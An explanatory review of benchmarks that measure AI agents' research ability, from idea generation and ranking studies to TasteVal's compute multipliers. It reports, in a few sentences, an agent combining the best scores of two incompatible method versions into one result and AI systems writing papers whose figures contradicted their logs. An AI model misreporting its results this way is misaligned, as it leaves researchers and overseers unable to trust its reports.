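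Changing the model and the scaffold affected the scores, but neither alternative matched the original papers on average. Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 62% of the papers' scores, compared with 39% for the average GPT-5 attempt, but Codex had twice the time and budget. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 averaged 24%, largely because it had no valid result on three tasks. In one of those, it combined the best scores of two incompatible versions of its method and reported them as a single result. Both models are older than the best ones in ASI-Bench, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22 points higher than GPT-5.5 when neither had any guidance on the method. Newer agents would therefore probably do better in ResearchGym too.

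### The limits of a fixed score

ASI-Bench and EXP-Bench can show how much an agent depends on instructions, but not whether it can invent a better method. Both compare an agent's work with a reference solution, so an agent that improved on the reference would score no higher than one that matched it, and might lose points for being different. ResearchGym can reward a new method because its score isn't capped at the human result.

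Even in ResearchGym, people have already made several of the decisions that open research requires, by choosing the question, collecting the data, finding strong baselines and defining success. They also know that an improvement is possible, because they selected papers whose authors had found one. ResearchGym also excludes theoretical and analytical papers, which a program cannot easily score.

Experimenters could withhold more than the method, and some variants of TasteVal hide the metric from the agent. But if agents also choose their own questions, a higher score no longer means better research, because each agent is studying something different.

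## Choosing a problem and proposing an idea

Unlike the agents in ResearchGym, a researcher who starts from nothing also has to choose the problem before there are any results. Most tests of this ability in AI systems therefore rely on people or other models to judge ideas from written descriptions.

### What a proposal has to contain

A topic such as "make language models more truthful" is too vague to be a research idea because it doesn't tell anyone what to do next. *AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to be much more specific. For each of its 100 tasks, half taken from workshops' calls for papers and half from open problems listed in surveys, the agent writes a proposal with a question, a hypothesis, a method, experiments, baselines, success criteria, related work, limitations and a resource plan. The plan has to fit a budget of four A100 GPUs, 200 GPU-hours,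 $200 for commercial models, eight weeks, and 40 hours of human labelling.

An AI judge scores the proposal from 1 to 5 on twelve points. Four concern validity, including whether the method addresses the stated problem and whether any result could prove the hypothesis false. Four concern novelty, which may lie in the problem, the method, the setting or the insight. The other four concern feasibility. A method fails on feasibility if, for example, it exceeds the budget or needs the label it is supposed to predict.

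A proposal can pass all these checks and still not be worth the effort. Its expected value depends on how much success would matter and how likely it is. In a made-up example, one idea would be worth 10 points if it worked and has a 10% chance of working, while a duller idea would be worth 3 points and has a 50% chance. Their expected values are 1 and 1.5, so the second is the better choice if both take the same effort. A reviewer who assumes that both will work would choose the first.

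AlphaIdeaBench tested eight published systems for generating ideas, all running the same strong model. Their proposals got nearly full marks for validity and feasibility, so the ranking mostly reflects novelty. No system averaged more than 1.87 for a new setting. The model largely determined which open problem a proposal addressed, while the scaffold determined whether the proposal tackled one problem or combined several.

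The reliability of these scores depends on the judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash. The team compared its novelty scores with scores derived from reviewers' comments on 600 conference papers. For the novelty of the problem and the method, the two scores matched exactly for only 43–58% of papers and were within one point of each other for 94–97%. The second range is weak evidence of agreement because the scores average about 3, and a judge that gave every paper a 3 would be within one point unless the reviewers' score was a 1 or a 5. Gemini had also converted the reviewers' comments into scores, so both sets of scores came from it. Nobody compared the validity and feasibility scores with human judgements.

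### Ideas from a model and from researchers

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is the best-known comparison of human and AI research ideas. In the study, 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) each wrote one idea about prompting, which means getting better results from a language model by changing its instructions. For each human idea, an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated one on the same topic, such as bias or mathematics.

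The human and AI proposals followed the same template, and a language model then rewrote them all in one style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell AI ideas from human ones were right half the time, no better than guessing. In the main study, 79 researchers reviewed the ideas without knowing their source.

On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. This difference remained when Si and colleagues averaged each idea's review scores, and when they compared each reviewer's scores for the two groups. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but chance could explain both differences.

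The researchers probably did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on. The agent wrote 4,000 ideas per topic and submitted the ones it ranked highest. Only about 200 of the 4,000 were distinct, so generating more would mostly have produced repeats.

The reviewers also agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. Si and colleagues split them into two groups and compared the ideas each group rated best and worst. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers agreed 66.0% of the time at the NeurIPS 2021 conference and 71.9% at ICLR 2024.

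### When experts carried out the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) then tested whether the ratings predicted how reviewers would judge the finished projects. In the study, 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea from the first study. AI had proposed 24 of the ideas and experts the other 19. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the method. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers judged the papers and code, again without knowing who had proposed the idea.

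| Average score (1–10) | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than those of the experts' ideas, which overtook them on all four measures. With only 43 projects, however, the experts' final lead could be due to chance. The study is therefore good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but much weaker evidence that the AI ideas were worse than the experts'.

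Poor execution doesn't obviously explain the fall. Reviewers rated both groups of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas and gave their code the same average score. But the researchers spent less time on AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for human ideas, which might have lowered the quality of those projects.

Luck in the first round of ratings may explain part of the 1.88-point fall. In 2024, the AI ideas as a whole scored about 5.5 for expected effectiveness, but the 24 that researchers carried out had scored 6.00. If those 24 scored higher only because their reviewers were generous, the advantage would disappear with new reviewers. That would explain at most about half a point of the fall, so most of it needs another explanation.

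### Why early ratings mislead

One explanation is that reviewers often rated what an idea would be worth if it worked. One reviewer wrote of an AI idea: "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper." In the 2024 reviews, overall scores tracked excitement much more closely than feasibility, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.10 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation).

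Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method had worked. They also noticed faults that were not visible in the proposals, such as weak baselines, unusual metrics and heavy compute requirements. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", did little better than prompting the model to be empathetic, a comparison that a proposal can omit without looking incomplete.

Reviewers may also credit a proposal for experiments that are later dropped. An AI idea called "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting" included having native speakers rate a model's answers, and this was a major reason reviewers found it exciting. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers made the same substitution for six of the AI ideas and none of the experts'. But leaving out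 those six didn't change the study's conclusions, so the substitutions explain only a small part of the fall.

The way the agent chose its ideas may have made things worse. Its ranking method was fairly good at guessing which of two conference submissions had been accepted, from proposal-style summaries alone. Using a ranker to pick the most acceptable-sounding of hundreds of proposals favours those that read well, whether or not the method works. The researchers' own ideas were not selected this way.

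The study covers only ideas about prompting from a 2024 model, and newer models may propose better ones. The problem with the ratings applies beyond this study, because anyone who rates an untested idea has to guess what the experiment will show.

### Letting a program run the experiments

When experiments require few resources, an agent can test ideas instead of having them rated. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that tests a model's ideas on two problems. One is speeding up training in an adapted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, and the other is improving the reinforcement-learning method GRPO for teaching a small model mathematics.

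The model describes an idea in words. A coding model then writes ten versions of the code change, and the system takes the first that fits into the existing program, runs it on GPUs and returns the score. In each new round, the model proposes some variations on ideas that beat the baseline and some ideas meant to differ from all earlier ones.

After ten rounds, the best speedrun program took 19.7 minutes, compared with 35.9 for the baseline and 2.1 minutes for the best human entry on the public leaderboard. On the mathematics task, the search raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem. The 0.6-point lead means little, because the search picked the highest of hundreds of scores on the same validation questions. The winning idea came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found that simplifying GRPO helped in this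 setup and then tuned the settings.

Most of the ideas didn't help. On the mathematics task, the ones that changed the algorithm averaged between 44.5% and 46.5%, depending on the model, below the baseline. The search succeeded because each failure took only one short run, so it could tolerate hundreds of them. Researchers have to choose more carefully when an idea needs 100 hours of an expert's time.

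A run can fail because of the model that wrote the code rather than the idea. On the mathematics task, 84% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas ran when it wrote the code itself, but only 42% ran when GPT-5 wrote it. Si and colleagues found promising ideas that their system couldn't run, so an automatic test favours ideas that are easy to program.

That bias became serious when they used the scores to train a model to propose better ideas. The average score rose but the best score didn't, because the model learned to repeat safe suggestions. Out of 128 speedrun ideas, the number that were one of two simple changes rose from 51 at the start of training to 119 at the end. A researcher looking for one very good idea would be worse off with a model trained this way.

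### Copied ideas and novelty checks

An idea can succeed in an experiment without being new. Si and colleagues found that several of the ideas in their search closely resembled papers from the previous three months. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed mixing information from the previous two or three words into each word's representation, much like the "canon layer" in a 2025 paper. The models couldn't search the literature and had probably not seen such recent papers in training, so they may have rediscovered these ideas independently. Si and colleagues take this as a sign that models could contribute to current research, although rediscovering a published method would not count as invention.

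A model can also reword an older method from its training data, and automatic checks easily miss this kind of copying. The 2024 agent removed ideas worded too similarly to its other ideas, which doesn't detect an idea taken from a paper. SciMON, one of the systems in AlphaIdeaBench, compares its ideas with papers it retrieves and rewrites each idea until it passes. A copied idea will pass if the rewriting changes its vocabulary but not its mechanism. The check also fails when the search doesn't find the original paper, which is most likely when the paper uses different terms.

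Human reviewers catch some of these cases. In the 2024 study, 80 of the 298 reviews linked to existing papers as evidence that an idea was not new. But the reviewers spent about half an hour on each idea, and they can't have known every relevant paper. AI reviewers may do worse. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites a finding that, compared with experts, they focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty. A high novelty score may therefore mean only that the reviewer didn't recognise the idea. To find a disguised copy, someone has to look up the closest papers and compare the methods step by step.

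### Comparing proposals with what researchers published

A benchmark can avoid ratings by looking at what researchers later chose to do. In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote more than 90,000 research proposals using only papers published by the end of 2025. The benchmark compares these proposals with papers that people published between January and August 2026. It covers machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (models that predict how an environment will change) and automated research.

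A language model summarizes each paper and proposal as a type of contribution, a problem, a motivation, an approach and a research plan. For each 2026 paper, a search finds the five most similar proposals, and an AI judge decides which of these parts any of them share with the paper. Matches on parts that papers rarely share count for more. Because researchers' ideas also differ, Zhong and colleagues compare the 2026 papers with one another and call the result the human level. The agents reached about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and 18% in their ideas.

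At a broad level, the agents did cover what people worked on. In automated research, agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash that could consult one another's proposals took up nearly all the popular tasks and methods. They reached only about half of the combinations of task and method, weighted by how often people used them. The more specific the comparison, the less they had in common with the human papers. The table shows the share of human papers in automated research that were matched on each part when every agent had an assigned topic:

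| Compared with the 2026 papers | Problem | Motivation | Approach | Research plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other 2026 papers | 19.10% | 38.29% | 4.49% | 2.99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5.28% | 14.08% | 1.58% | 0.53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 3.35% | 4.75% | 0.44% | 0.09% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents can identify what to work on but not how to pursue it. DeepSeek fits this fairly well, since it fell furthest behind on approaches and plans. But Llama 4 Scout was at about a third of the human level on both problems and approaches, so it already lagged in choosing a specific problem.

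One of their examples shows how approaches to the same problem can differ. Some language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a component called the router selects a few of them for each word. Fetching experts that are not in fast memory takes time. The human researchers retrained the router to reuse recently selected experts. One proposal from the AI model Qwen3.8-27B was to leave the language model unchanged and predict which experts it would need, so that a program could load them in advance. Another of its proposals was to retrain the router. The prediction approach is not obviously worse than retraining the router.

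The human level is also a demanding standard. An author writing in August 2026 could respond to papers from January, while the agents' knowledge of the literature stopped in 2025. Human papers also far outnumbered the 300 proposals in a typical group, so each paper was more likely to have a close match. When Zhong and colleagues had two of the models write as many proposals as there were papers, matching rose slightly and then levelled off well below the human level.

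### Whether matching penalises originality

One objection is that a truly original proposal would match nothing and so score zero. To address this, Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers judge 96 proposals, half of which had a human counterpart, and 96 of the 2026 papers, without knowing which were which. If the unmatched proposals were opportunities that people had overlooked, reviewers should have rated them well.

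The unmatched proposals scored 46.6 out of 100 for expected success, compared with 54.2 for the matched ones and about 71 for the human papers. Zhong and colleagues infer that unmatched proposals tend to be weaker, not just different.

This answer is only partly convincing. The overall ratings of matched and unmatched proposals were almost the same (39.2 and 37.9), and both groups scored 11 points below the papers they were compared with. The reviewers could often tell the proposals from the papers, since they labelled the proposals as AI-generated in 86% of reviews and the papers in 39%. The papers also had an advantage because they described research that people had finished and chosen to publish, while the proposals were untested. Expected success is also the kind of guess that proved unreliable in the 2025 execution study.

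The averages also don't show whether a few of the unmatched proposals were excellent. One reviewer gave an unmatched proposal from Claude Haiku 4.5 an overall score of 75 and mistook it for a human paper. Researchers would have to carry out such proposals to learn whether they were overlooked opportunities.

The results for individual models are a stronger reason to doubt that matching measures taste. Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 model, matched the most human ideas but received by far the lowest ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the highest ratings but was among the models that matched the fewest. This may be because vague or conventional proposals are easier to match. Zhong and colleagues didn't test the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it's unclear how close the best current systems would come.

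### Agreeing with researchers about good ideas

A model that cannot propose good ideas might still recognise them, which would help when there are thousands to choose from. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on AI safety research, which aims to reduce the risks from AI systems. (TasteVal is a different test.) Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

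At first, the researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. When a researcher was strongly confident in a judgement after the discussion, colleagues who had not taken part in it agreed 68% of the time. Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. A more common calculation gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

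The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on other tests, were close to chance. With so few pairs, each figure is uncertain by about ten points either way. The ranking of the models therefore means little, but the gap between the best model and the researchers is probably real.

Opus 4.6 wrote each proposal in answer to a question. Part of the gap arises because the models focused on how well the proposal answered that question, which the rubric instructed judges not to do. Fable 5 agreed with researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Its overall agreement was 60%, so it must have agreed with them on only about four of the 18 pairs that answered the same question, far worse than guessing. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on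 those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points on average. A better prompt might close some of the gap without any improvement in the models' judgement of research.

The 77% comes only from pairs chosen because one researcher had a clear preference, so it is weak evidence of how often experts agree on ordinary proposals. It also measures agreement, not whether the preferred research would turn out better. Before the discussion, each researcher had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. If their first impressions favour exciting proposals, as in the 2024 study, a model could agree with them perfectly and still choose badly.

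### Predicting which idea will work

Some ideas can be compared by their results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs to predict which method had scored better on most of the paper's benchmarks, and let it search older papers. To keep the model from remembering the answers, they included in every test pair at least one idea published after the model's training data ended.

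On 1,585 test pairs, the trained system was right 77% of the time. Without this training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time did about as well as guessing. Wen and colleagues also gave 45 difficult pairs to 25 NLP experts, five for each topic. A majority vote of the experts was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). The most accurate experts on each topic, selected after their answers were scored, were right on 27 pairs in total.

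A difference of seven pairs out of 45 is weak evidence that the system is better than experts, who spent about nine minutes on each pair. The experts did no better than a coin toss, yet their individual predictions agreed with the majority 75% of the time, so they seem to have shared wrong intuitions. People were often misled on a set of pairs chosen because the more mathematically complex idea had lost, but the system was not.

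These results are compatible with TASTE. Wen and colleagues trained a model for one narrow task with a known answer, while Baig and colleagues asked general-purpose models to predict researchers' opinions. A safety proposal can be better because its question matters more, which a benchmark score doesn't measure. Together, the two studies suggest that copying experts' preferences may be a poor way to find methods that work, at least when the experts haven't had long to think.

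A much smaller model can learn the same skill. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on pairs of methods from public leaderboards. It was right on 77.1% of test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. Many of these pairs combine results from different papers, which may have used different settings or data. Wen and colleagues avoided such pairs for that reason. The small model may also have learned some of the published results before this training.

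Both datasets rely on published results, so a method that beat a badly tuned baseline still counts as the better idea. They also include only methods that somebody thought worth publishing. A more realistic test used 35 unpublished projects from Si and colleagues' execution study, including some that began as AI ideas. Wen and colleagues' system picked the better idea in 63.6% of those comparisons, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. A lab that could run only one of two experiments could use the system to choose between them, but it would need another way to decide whether either was worth running, because both ideas could be bad.

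## Designing experiments and reading their results

After choosing a problem, a researcher must decide which experiment to run next, when to give up on an approach and whether an apparent improvement is real. Jaffe and Sherburn call skill at these decisions experimental taste. In *TastyBench* (2025), Mahajan and colleagues had already argued that it multiplies the value of computing power, because a model that picks the right experiment learns more from less computing.

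### Choosing the next run

In an example task from TasteVal, the researcher receives about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, some of it spam, cookie notices and nearly empty pages. The researcher selects 500 million tokens, and a fixed program trains a small language model on them. The score is the model's average error when it predicts clean text in the nine languages. Each language counts equally, although the pool contains 1.21 billion tokens of German and only 12 million of Zulu. The researcher has 40 hours on one GPU.

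A sensible first experiment gives every language an equal share, about 55.5 million tokens, which means using the Zulu text between four and five times. The result will probably be poor, but it gives the researcher a baseline score for each language.

The researcher could then remove the cookie notices. This will almost certainly help, so the researcher would learn very little from a run that tests nothing else. A yes-or-no result expected with 95% confidence carries 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit when both results are equally likely. It is much harder to guess whether Zulu text is still useful on its fifth repetition, and the answer affects how to divide the budget among the languages. But even a run with an uncertain result isn't worth the GPU time if the researcher would take the same next step either way.

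Researchers can abandon an approach more easily if they have decided in advance what would count as failure. For example, they might decide to cancel any run that is still behind the baseline halfway through training. Without such a rule, they can always find a reason to wait longer or try one more setting.

To tell whether an improvement is real, the researcher needs to know how much scores vary by chance. The training program in this task fixes the random seed, so the researcher would have to repeat runs while varying something else, such as the order of the documents. These runs use GPU time without improving the score, but a researcher who skips them may use the rest of the budget on a gain that was only luck.

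### How TasteVal separates judgement from coding

An agent that designs a good experiment scores nothing if it can't program it. To avoid measuring coding skill, Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words and reads a report of the results. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code scaffold, writes and runs the program.

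The Coder isn't allowed to fill in important missing details, interpret the results or suggest what to try next. One monitoring model rejects descriptions that would leave research decisions to the Coder, and another checks the reports for advice and for scores the Researcher shouldn't see. The Researcher can change its plans after each result, unlike the proposal judges that Baig and colleagues tested.

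The benchmark has eight tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that future models cannot train on them. A run ends after 40 hours of H100 GPU use or 120 hours overall. Time spent thinking doesn't count towards the GPU budget. The Researcher sees its validation scores throughout the run and marks one submission as final. That submission's score on hidden test data decides the outcome.

The study covers 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, with six runs per task. It also includes 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who directed the same Coder with the same budgets. The best human attempt at each task is the expert baseline.

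Dividing the work this way could hold models back, since the Researcher never sees the code. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by having Opus 4.8 do both jobs. Its result hardly changed, although it did about three times as many training runs and was slightly more likely to chase random variation in the validation score.

### Two ways to compare a model with an expert

The compute multiplier compares how much GPU time the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

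compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours to reach the score / model's GPU-hours to reach the same score

The multiplier is the time the expert needed to reach the best score that both achieved, divided by the time the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts needed about 7% of its budget, or less than three hours, to match its final result.

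The performance multiplier ignores speed and compares the final scores. A naive solution counts as 0 and the expert baseline as 1:

performance multiplier = (model's final score − naive score) / (expert's final score − naive score)

Suppose that in the language task the naive solution has an error of 4.0, the expert's solution 3.5 and the model's 3.45 (invented figures). The model's performance multiplier is (3.45 − 4.0) / (3.5 − 4.0) = 1.1, so its improvement over the naive solution was 10% larger than the expert's.

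The compute multiplier is hard to measure for models far below or far above the experts. Once a model passes the experts' best score, for instance, the formula measures how quickly it reached that score but not how far it exceeded it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with whichever of three references (GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5) is closest to it in time. They then convert the result to the expert scale, using models that can be compared with two neighbouring references.

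### Results against the experts

These are the results for some of the models, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Best expert attempts | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 (0.71–1.15) |
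| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| o3 | 0.08 (0.04–0.16) | 0.43 (0.18–0.61) |

In the standard scaffold, Opus 5.5 is the only model whose interval for the compute multiplier lies entirely above 1. Its runs cost an average of $282 each, including GPU time, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run, including salary.

The intervals are wide mainly because a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude from one task to another, and there are only eight tasks. They also leave out the uncertainty in the experts' results, which Jaffe and Sherburn treated as fixed while resampling the tasks and the models' runs. Each task had an average of three experts, and results differed greatly between people, so another group of experts might have set quite a different baseline.

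The human comparison is biased in both directions. The baseline uses the best attempt per task, which makes it harder to beat, but the experts had to get used to directing a Coder that doesn't guess. The monitor rejected an average of 5.6 experiments per human run, usually because the descriptions were too vague, compared with 0.5 per Opus 5.5 run. The human rejection rate fell by 69% between the first and last ten GPU-hours, so the experts were evidently still learning how to use the setup. Rejections used no GPU time and therefore didn't directly lower the experts' scores.

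More thinking helped the models. Opus 5's compute multiplier rose from 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting to 1.29 at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a scaffold that made Opus 5 write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the running experiment finished first. With the scaffold, it often predicted results in numbers and listed conditions for stopping a run, as a careful researcher would. Its compute efficiency was 1.38 times as high as without the extra thinking, at 53% more cost, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 means there may have been no improvement.

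### Faster progress on one measure

The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025. Since the release of GPT-5.2 that month, it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier has doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period (8.4 to 29.8), with no significant acceleration.

Both trends can be true because progress on a task usually slows down. Suppose an expert's performance reaches 0.8 after 10 GPU-hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. Three models that each use the full 40 hours would then compare with the expert like this:

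| Model's final performance | Expert's time to reach it | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 hours | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 20 hours | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 40 hours | 1 |

From the top row to the bottom, performance improves by a quarter while the compute multiplier quadruples.

The actual results follow a similar pattern. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 about eight months later, and Opus 5.5 followed nine months after that. Performance rose by a factor of 1.6 in each step, while the compute multiplier rose by a factor of 3.5 in the first and 8.2 in the second. As models approach the scores at which experts made slow progress, the same gain in score corresponds to a larger saving in GPU time. Some of the acceleration in the compute multiplier may therefore come from the slowdown in the experts' progress, rather than from models improving faster at designing experiments.

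Jaffe and Sherburn found that the recent doubling time stayed at about three months when they used other references or left out the newest models, so the trend is fairly robust as a description of these tasks. The evidence that performance did not accelerate is weaker. The test didn't confirm a change in the performance trend, but it didn't rule one out either, and the most likely date for a change was also December 2025.

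The compute multiplier is more useful to a company with a limited supply of GPUs, which is why forecasters of AI progress are interested in it. Someone who wants the best possible model and can wait may care more about a final improvement 14% greater than the expert's than about reaching the expert's level sooner.

### Telling a real gain from noise

The models still handled random variation worse than the experts did. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts used their first experiment to measure how much scores varied between runs, and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with another seed.

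A gain that passes the experts' rule may still not be real. If the experts measured the variation as a standard deviation, a change with no effect would pass in about one comparison in four, because both runs vary. But the rule is easy to apply, and it saves the researcher from following up many small gains that are due to chance.

Fable 5.1 also tended to put several training runs into a single experiment, while the experts usually changed one thing at a time. In an average run, an expert proposed 49 experiments and cancelled about five. Fable 5.1 proposed 24 and cancelled fewer than one on average, typically because of a bug in the code. With several training runs in each experiment, it had fewer chances to stop a bad idea early. It still had a higher compute multiplier than the experts, so its other choices must have made up for these habits.

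Older models such as o1 had a more basic weakness, as they mostly tried different settings for their first valid submission. Only 21% of GPT-5's runs still improved their chosen submission after 30 GPU-hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

A model can also misreport its results. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested nine AI systems on open scientific problems, and some of the resulting papers gave figures that contradicted the systems' logs, according to Inc. Russia.

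### Predicting the result before the run

A researcher who can reliably predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. To test models on this, Jaffe and Sherburn used 1,173 experiments that models and experts had completed on four of the tasks. Each model was given the description of an experiment and the results of earlier ones from the same run, then predicted the score.

The researchers calculated each error by dividing the prediction's miss by the average change in score from one experiment to the next. If scores changed by 0.02 on average, a prediction that missed by 0.01 would have an error of 0.5. They capped errors at 2 so that a few wild guesses would not dominate the average.

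Predicting that an experiment will repeat the latest score gives an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because scores vary with the seed. The models have closed about half the gap between these figures. Predicting the best score so far is a better simple rule, with an error of 0.561, and the models have closed somewhat less than half the gap between that and 0.211.

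Progress on this test has been gradual, at about 0.05 a year. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030, with an interval from October 2029 to December 2031. For now, even strong models must run many experiments whose results a better forecaster could have predicted.

### Known parts and new ones

Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 search the literature and classify 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, to see where the good scores came from. They used the same scheme for the experts' entries. A submission is tuned if it follows an existing recipe, composed if it combines published components, modified if it changes the structure of a published component, and invented if it contains a component absent from the literature.

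There were no inventions among the 540 or among about 1,600 experiments from the best tenth of runs, even though the latter group included ideas that failed or never ran. Nearly three quarters of the experts' entries were composed, and none was invented.

Submissions were mostly tuned in runs with a compute multiplier below 0.5 and mostly composed in runs above that level. Stronger models may both combine methods more often and choose better experiments, so this pattern doesn't prove that combining methods improves the multiplier. Modified submissions made up at most one in 30 of each model's submissions before GPT-5.6 Sol, and have become more common since.

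The analysis shows that a researcher can match or beat these experts without inventing a component, but not that the models are unable to invent one. The tasks reward a better score whether or not the method is new, and the sample for each model is small. If one in ten of a model's submissions contained an invention, there would still be a 4% chance that a sample of 30 included none.

Fable 5 may also have misclassified some components. A poor literature search cannot explain the result, because missing an earlier paper would have made Fable 5 more likely to call a copied component an invention. However, a very strict idea of what counts as new could have made it less likely to call a new component an invention.

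The category also excludes new combinations of known parts, which can be original research if their results hold up. One good score on one task is weak evidence that they do, unless ablations and runs with other seeds and other data support it.

### Hiding the score

In most research, nobody supplies a quick and accurate measure of progress. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore made harder versions of four tasks, in which the model had no validation data, scoring program or scores. They told the model that it would be scored on hidden data, but not how the score would be calculated.

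On the ordinary versions of these four tasks, Opus 5 had a compute multiplier of 1.12, which fell to 0.54 when the score was hidden. The older Opus 4.5's multiplier fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The models kept 49% and 40% of their original multipliers, but the 95% intervals run from 19% to 104% and from 13% to 110%. Both intervals include 100%, which would mean no change, so four tasks are too few to establish that hiding the score made a difference. If it did, the two multipliers fell by similar proportions, which gives no sign that newer models depend less on a visible score.

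In almost every run, the models built their own test sets. Opus 5 often looked for public data resembling what it thought the hidden data would contain. Opus 4.5 usually set aside some of its training data, and its measurements often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing a good substitute measure is part of designing an experiment, and the ordinary tasks don't test it.

The experts never tried the harder versions. The figures compare models that weren't shown their scores with people who were, so they probably understate how well the models would do against experts under the same conditions.

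### Taste or skill at raising a score

Every TasteVal task is an optimisation problem, so the benchmark arguably measures how efficiently a model improves a metric rather than research taste. In the language task, discovering why repeated Zulu text stops helping could be useful to everyone who trains multilingual models, but it wouldn't count towards the score unless it lowered the error within 40 GPU-hours. An experiment that convincingly ruled out a popular explanation wouldn't count either.

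Jaffe and Sherburn accept much of this. They write that progress on the benchmark has come mainly from better tuning and moderately difficult adaptations of existing methods, and that it may slow if further gains require new ideas. They also say they do not measure the choice of problems, which is part of their own definition of research taste.

With 40 GPU-hours and a few dozen experiments, a Researcher can't try everything, so its results depend on which experiments it chooses and what it learns from them. Models with the same Coder and budget ended up with very different scores. The objection therefore goes too far if it treats optimisation as mechanical. A high compute multiplier is good evidence of skill at designing experiments towards a known goal, but little evidence of whether the model would choose a worthwhile goal or notice that an unexpected result mattered more than the score.

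Agents did much worse on InnovationEval, which tests whether they can discover a training technique as effective as one from a recent paper they have never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The paper's technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. In early results, the best agents achieved at most 15% of the technique's improvement, even with thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time.

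This result is compatible with TasteVal's because the two benchmarks use very different human standards. TasteVal's experts had 40 GPU-hours to do as well as they could on an assigned task. InnovationEval's standard is a technique that had already succeeded, and nobody knows how many other researchers tried to improve the same kind of training and failed. The first version of InnovationEval also covers only one technique. But a model that beats experts at combining known methods can evidently still fall far short of a successful new method.

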